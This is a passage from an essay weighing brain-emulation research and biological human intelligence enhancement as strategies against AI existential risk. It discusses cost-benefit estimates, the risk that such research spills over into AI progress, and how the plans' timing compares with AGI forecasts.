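Binder sees emulations mattering only if governments impose a moratorium that lasts long enough for someone to build them. In his calculation AGI already exists and helps with the work, which takes *T* = 12 months. He guesses that $100 million spent beforehand would shorten this by Δ = 0.3 months, about nine days. The money makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those nine days. If it has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, then:

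gain ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*)

A very fragile moratorium would collapse before the emulations were ready in any case, and a very stable one would last long enough without the extra money. The gain is largest in between, when *h* = 1/*T*:

maximum gain = Δ/(e*T*) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The moratorium is unlikely to have exactly that fragility, so Binder lowers the figure to 0.3 percent. He then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10 percent chance that the world could agree on a moratorium if they are, and a 10-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Multiplying these four figures gives a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

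The formula is sound, but the inputs are guesses. The 12-month estimate is at least based on known laboratory steps, while the nine-day estimate depends on how much of today's research would still be useful to an AGI, which nobody knows. Raising both of the 10 percent chances to 50 percent would make the result 25 times larger.

The calculation also leaves out the moratorium Yudkowsky wants, which would begin before AGI. Human researchers would then have to do the work, and *T* might be 20 years or more. To get the same 0.9 percent, the $100 million would have to save six months. That doesn't seem far-fetched, because the whole field spends only tens of millions of dollars a year and Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for the first convincing emulation of a small animal. Emulation research looks considerably better in this case than in Binder's, provided it doesn't undermine the moratorium.

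### How large is the spillover?

Binder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would make AI arrive only about a day sooner. He reasons that neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and that emulation would be a small part of neuroscience. The estimate is rough, and it comes from an appendix that the AI model Claude mostly wrote. Still, the LessWrong critic agrees that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress.

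Binder and the critic are partly answering different questions. Binder averages over all the possible results of the funding, and the most likely result is modest progress that helps nobody much. The critic asks what must have happened if a project gets close to a real emulation. The average spillover can be small even if the spillover is large in the rare case where the research succeeds, which is the only case that could produce emulations.

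They also disagree about whether AI developers would gain much by copying parts of the brain. Binder thinks they would gain little, because purpose-built AI will do almost any intellectual work better and more cheaply than an emulated person. The critic thinks the brain has abilities that AI still lacks, and points out that the emulation strategy depends on this. If an emulation could make itself intelligent enough to rescue humanity, researchers must already have put that ability into a computer, and others could take it.

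A commenter objected that the leak of ideas from brain research to AI doesn't matter in practice. If governments don't stop AI companies, the companies will build superintelligence without help from brain research, and if governments do stop them, the leak is harmless. The first claim seems right given how close AGI looks. The second is doubtful, because a moratorium can restrict large computing centres far more easily than it can stop people from having ideas or running small experiments. The critic argues that emulation research would then become a way of continuing AGI research under another name, and would supply algorithms that make the moratorium hard to maintain. Yudkowsky's version might require twenty years of emulation research, which would leave plenty of time for that to happen.

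## Could enhanced humans make AI safe in time?

Enhancing people biologically avoids much of the danger that critics see in emulation research. It starts from brains that already work, so nobody has to reproduce their abilities in software that AI developers could copy. However, an enhanced person can't be run at a thousand times normal speed or copied a million times. This makes a sudden takeover less likely, but it also means that enhancement can't supply the large numbers of fast researchers that made emulation attractive.

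### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky advises humanity to "back off and augment". In a 2023 interview he said people on a saner planet would shut down AI development and work on becoming smarter, though he would exempt AI built only for biology from the shutdown. He called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass" and did not expect the world to try it. He discussed enhancement again in an interview with Daniel Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares.

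*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, gives the fullest explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable but that people today can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems convincing. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to turn lead into gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes by trying things out, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think AI can solve alignment, because an AI able to do so would be smart enough to be dangerous, and people couldn't check its answer.

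Supporters hope that people somewhat smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, so some people can evidently get hard things right without much trial and error. Enhanced people would also keep ordinary human motives, and they would only need to be smart enough to design a safe superintelligence, without being superintelligent themselves.

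The argument's weak point is its assumption that greater intelligence brings greater self-knowledge. Einstein, for example, spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. If overconfidence is the main problem, stricter review and slower schedules might reduce it without enhancing anyone. Someone who thinks alignment mostly needs more time and money could call for the halt on AI development without calling for enhancement.

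The plan requires the halt. *Resources for Chapter 13*, also on the book's website, calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, which they would not have during a race. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they answer no, and suggest that someone who began building cyborg horses in 1908 would not have kept up with the Model T. Shulman, who had earlier made the case for emulation, largely agrees. In his *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he expects enhanced people to have only a few weeks or months before AI surpasses them. Any benefit would have to come from better decisions early on, such as those that help align the first AGI.

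Yudkowsky also doubted in 2023 that there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up. A commenter on *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* specified "adult" enhancement because AI seemed likely to arrive before a new generation could grow up and solve the problem.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected smarter people to speed up both AI and the work on controlling it, but thought the control problem would benefit more because it depends on foresight, since people can't safely learn by trial and error. He also thought a more capable society would be more likely to see that the problem needs solving. That is a reason to enhance people sooner, even if it also brings AI somewhat sooner.

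### Ways to raise intelligence

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above average intelligence. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is a nominal IQ of 205, which no existing test can measure. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion would reach it. He chose this target because he thinks safe AGI requires solving philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve within a few decades.

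One objection is that evolution would probably have already found any simple change that improved brains without drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen replies that people can now tolerate drawbacks their ancestors couldn't. For example, a brain that uses more energy isn't much of a burden when food is plentiful.

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (Denecke and Korpan, 2023) proposes enhancing adults by editing the genes in their brains. Scientists would identify genetic variants that are more common in people who score well on intelligence tests, then write many of them into living brain cells with a tool such as CRISPR. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

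Doctors already use gene therapy against cancer and single-gene disorders, and researchers are trying to get editing tools into the brain to treat Huntington's disease. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade* pointed to work that uses ultrasound to carry genes across the blood-brain barrier. But raising intelligence would take many edits in each of billions of cells, and the tools damage some of the DNA they cut. Nobody has shown that gene editing makes an adult smarter. It may not work even with perfect delivery because, as Shulman notes, much of the variation in human ability comes from genes that act during early brain development. Changing those genes in an adult won't redo that development.

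Embryo selection acts before that development begins. Parents undergoing IVF can have their embryos' genomes read and implant the one with the best polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants. Companies already offer this to reduce disease risk. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains more than 12 percent of the differences in IQ between people. Siblings differ by only about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people do, and the best of ten embryos should score about 1.54 standard deviations above their average, so:

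expected gain ≈ 15 × √(0.12 / 2) × 1.54 ≈ 6 IQ points

The real gain is probably smaller, because part of such a score's accuracy reflects differences in the homes people grow up in, which don't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents. Even a gain of six points won't produce many people who can do things that von Neumann couldn't.

Benson-Tilsen has much more faith in germline engineering, which means building a cell with a great many favourable variants and growing a child from it. Laboratories might edit stem cells repeatedly, pick out whole chromosomes, or run cells through several rounds of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, and keep the best each time. He estimates that ten standard deviations of selection on the score would be possible for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, once somebody can induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture.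 He rounds the correlation between score and IQ down to one third:

gain in IQ = 10 × ⅓ × 15 = 50 points

The main obstacle is the cell's epigenome, the chemical state that controls which genes the cell uses. An engineered cell needs the right epigenome to develop into a healthy baby, and nobody fully knows how to produce that state. The arithmetic also depends on the variants' effects continuing to add up far outside the range in which scientists measured them.

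Even if they do, a gain of 50 points would take the child of average parents to about 150, a level that roughly one person in 2,000 already reaches. That is well short of Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations, which would take 21 standard deviations of selection at the same accuracy. More accurate scores or exceptional parents would reduce the selection needed.

Brain-computer interfaces let paralysed people type and move a cursor, but it is harder to see how they would make a healthy person smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their online answer about keeping pace with AI that a screen already puts information into the brain quite well. An implant would have to load knowledge in a form that fits a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing what that form is. If they partly worked it out, AI researchers might use the discovery first, so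 this kind of enhancement also has a spillover problem. Shulman thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought, not the bandwidth of communication. He sees more promise in using implants to let American and Chinese leaders check that the other side is telling the truth about an AGI treaty.

Benson-Tilsen is more interested in wiring brain tissue to other brain tissue, between distant regions of one brain or between two people, because neurons can organize themselves around new connections. He guesses that connecting regions of one brain would take more than a million links to have a major effect. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. He doesn't estimate how large the gain would be. He also discusses transplanting lab-grown neurons and using signalling molecules to restore a childlike ability to learn, both of which are highly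 speculative. He dismisses existing cognitive drugs as too weak to matter.

### The timing

A child conceived today would start doing research in about 20 to 25 years. Germline engineering would take longer because the technology isn't ready. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay about human intelligence amplification, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, thought $200 million to $1 billion might make it technically possible in five to ten years. On that estimate, the first engineered researchers would be 25 to 35 years away.

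Enhancing adults avoids the wait for children to grow up, but it may not be quicker overall. *We have to Upgrade* guessed that people could upgrade themselves in about 15 years and would lose control of AI in about six. In the replies, one person thought 30 years was possible only with radical breakthroughs, and another, who had left a neuroscience PhD, said 50 to 75. In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen expects adult methods to take decades without funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn from billions of existing people, but a researcher who tries a new brain treatment may wait a year for a single data point. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe but reveal little about how it would affect human intelligence. Even if the treatment works, the patient might need years to develop new ways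 of thinking.

Suppose, generously, that an adult method works in ten years and that the first people to use it need five more to learn the field. How likely they are to beat AGI depends on the yearly chance *h* that AGI arrives. If that chance stays constant:

chance that AGI has not arrived after *t* years = (1 − *h*)^*t*

The *FAQ* uses a 5 or 10 percent chance of AGI each year as an illustration, and the table adds 20 percent, which is also illustrative. At 20 percent a year, the chance of AGI reaches 50 percent in about three years, close to Hassabis's forecast. By AGI, Benson-Tilsen means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation, which is a much more demanding definition than Legg's.

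| Who starts research | Years from now | AGI at 5% a year | AGI at 10% a year | AGI at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced adults | 15 | 46% | 21% | 4% |
| Children conceived now | 20–25 | 28–36% | 7–12% | about 1% or less |
| Engineered children | 25–35 | 17–28% | 3–7% | under 1% |

Each percentage is the chance that these people start work before AGI arrives. If they then need ten years to solve the problem, the figures fall by about 40 percent in the first AGI column, 65 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third.

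Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. He doubts that anyone should be so sure it will. In his view current AI gets most of its ability by copying what people have already worked out, and still lags well behind them at forming good new concepts. That argument gets weaker as AI does more original research. He also makes a point that doesn't depend on it: a slow method can be worth speeding up even if it will probably come too late. If enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years and more funding brings that forward to 40, the funding helps whenever AGI would have arrived in between:

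reduction in risk = (1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

This comes to about 5 percentage points at 5 percent a year and 1 point at 10 percent, which would still be a very large benefit. But at 20 percent, it is only about 0.01 percentage points. The formula also assumes that enhancement certainly works and that somebody knows how to save ten years, so these figures are upper limits.

A moratorium would improve the odds far more than faster laboratory work could. If it had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, and AGI followed soon after a collapse, it would have a 49 to 60 percent chance of lasting the 25 to 35 years that engineered children need. If the chance of collapse were 10 percent each year, the odds would be no better than in the table's 10 percent column. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause needs a plan for what comes next, and that bringing the solution forward by a year helps as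 much as making the pause last a year longer. This is a good reason to begin the research before a moratorium exists, though it gives no reason to expect one to last for decades.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Enhanced people might also build dangerous AI faster. While discussing emulation research, Byrnes said he expects them to do better work on both safety and capabilities, leaving the world in roughly the same position. A LessWrong commenter had raised a similar objection to emulations in 2012.

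In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects reasons why enhancement could help capabilities research more than alignment research, though he doesn't endorse them all. Capabilities researchers can work in parallel, run experiments and quickly see what succeeds. Alignment researchers have few useful experiments, and each researcher has to understand many earlier failures before making progress, so adding clever people helps less. Regulation benefits least, because it depends on explaining, negotiating and waiting for people to change their minds. The problem would remain under a moratorium, because the research that is hardest to police depends mostly on good ideas, and enhancement would supply more people who have them.

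Benson-Tilsen argues the other side in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Building an AI that does good takes much more understanding than building one that does harm, and safety researchers may get only one try, so he thinks extra brainpower would help safety more than it would help AI development. This is close to Bostrom's argument. Benson-Tilsen also thinks smarter AI researchers would find it harder to ignore the danger, especially if most people who were clearly smarter than them were telling them to stop. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, companies would have less excuse for building AGI to cure them.

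He also briefly argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger, since making everyone less intelligent surely wouldn't and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. But the claim about lower intelligence isn't obvious. If the danger comes from AI research, and that research needs clever people, less intelligent people might well take longer to build AGI.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* observed that several million people probably have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them work on reducing the danger from AI. Many of the most capable people who do work on AI are building it, despite years of warnings. No one has evidence that judgment improves at levels of intelligence nobody has reached, though it might. The behavior of people who are already very intelligent is still some evidence against the 50-point version of the plan, which would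 mostly produce more people like them.

Enhancement might also change people's values. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a small risk if enhancement is modest, because enhanced people would have nearly the same brains and emotions as everyone else. But Yudkowsky has also warned that selecting for one trait changes others too, as animal breeders know, and that people bred to be nicer than anyone in history might turn out strange. A more ordinary danger is that researchers, who can measure IQ but have no comparable test for wisdom, might produce people who are much more capable but no more careful. Benson-Tilsen hopes that if enough people use the technology, some will happen to have these other qualities as well.

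That hope requires wide access to enhancement, which he also favours on moral grounds. He thinks limiting enhancement to good people would be largely unworkable and cause justified conflict, and that if everyone has it, the majority can still restrain a reckless few. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine a team of visibly altruistic people, enhanced slowly and working in a well-designed institution. They accept that others may reasonably fear a power grab.

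Only adult enhancement really allows that kind of selection, because a project can choose volunteers who have already shown good judgment and want to work on alignment. An engineered child can't consent, and nobody can know at conception what that child will care about at 25. Some of these children might prefer to build AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks germline engineering is the method most likely to work, but it would give the people planning the transition to AGI very little say in what the enhanced generation does.
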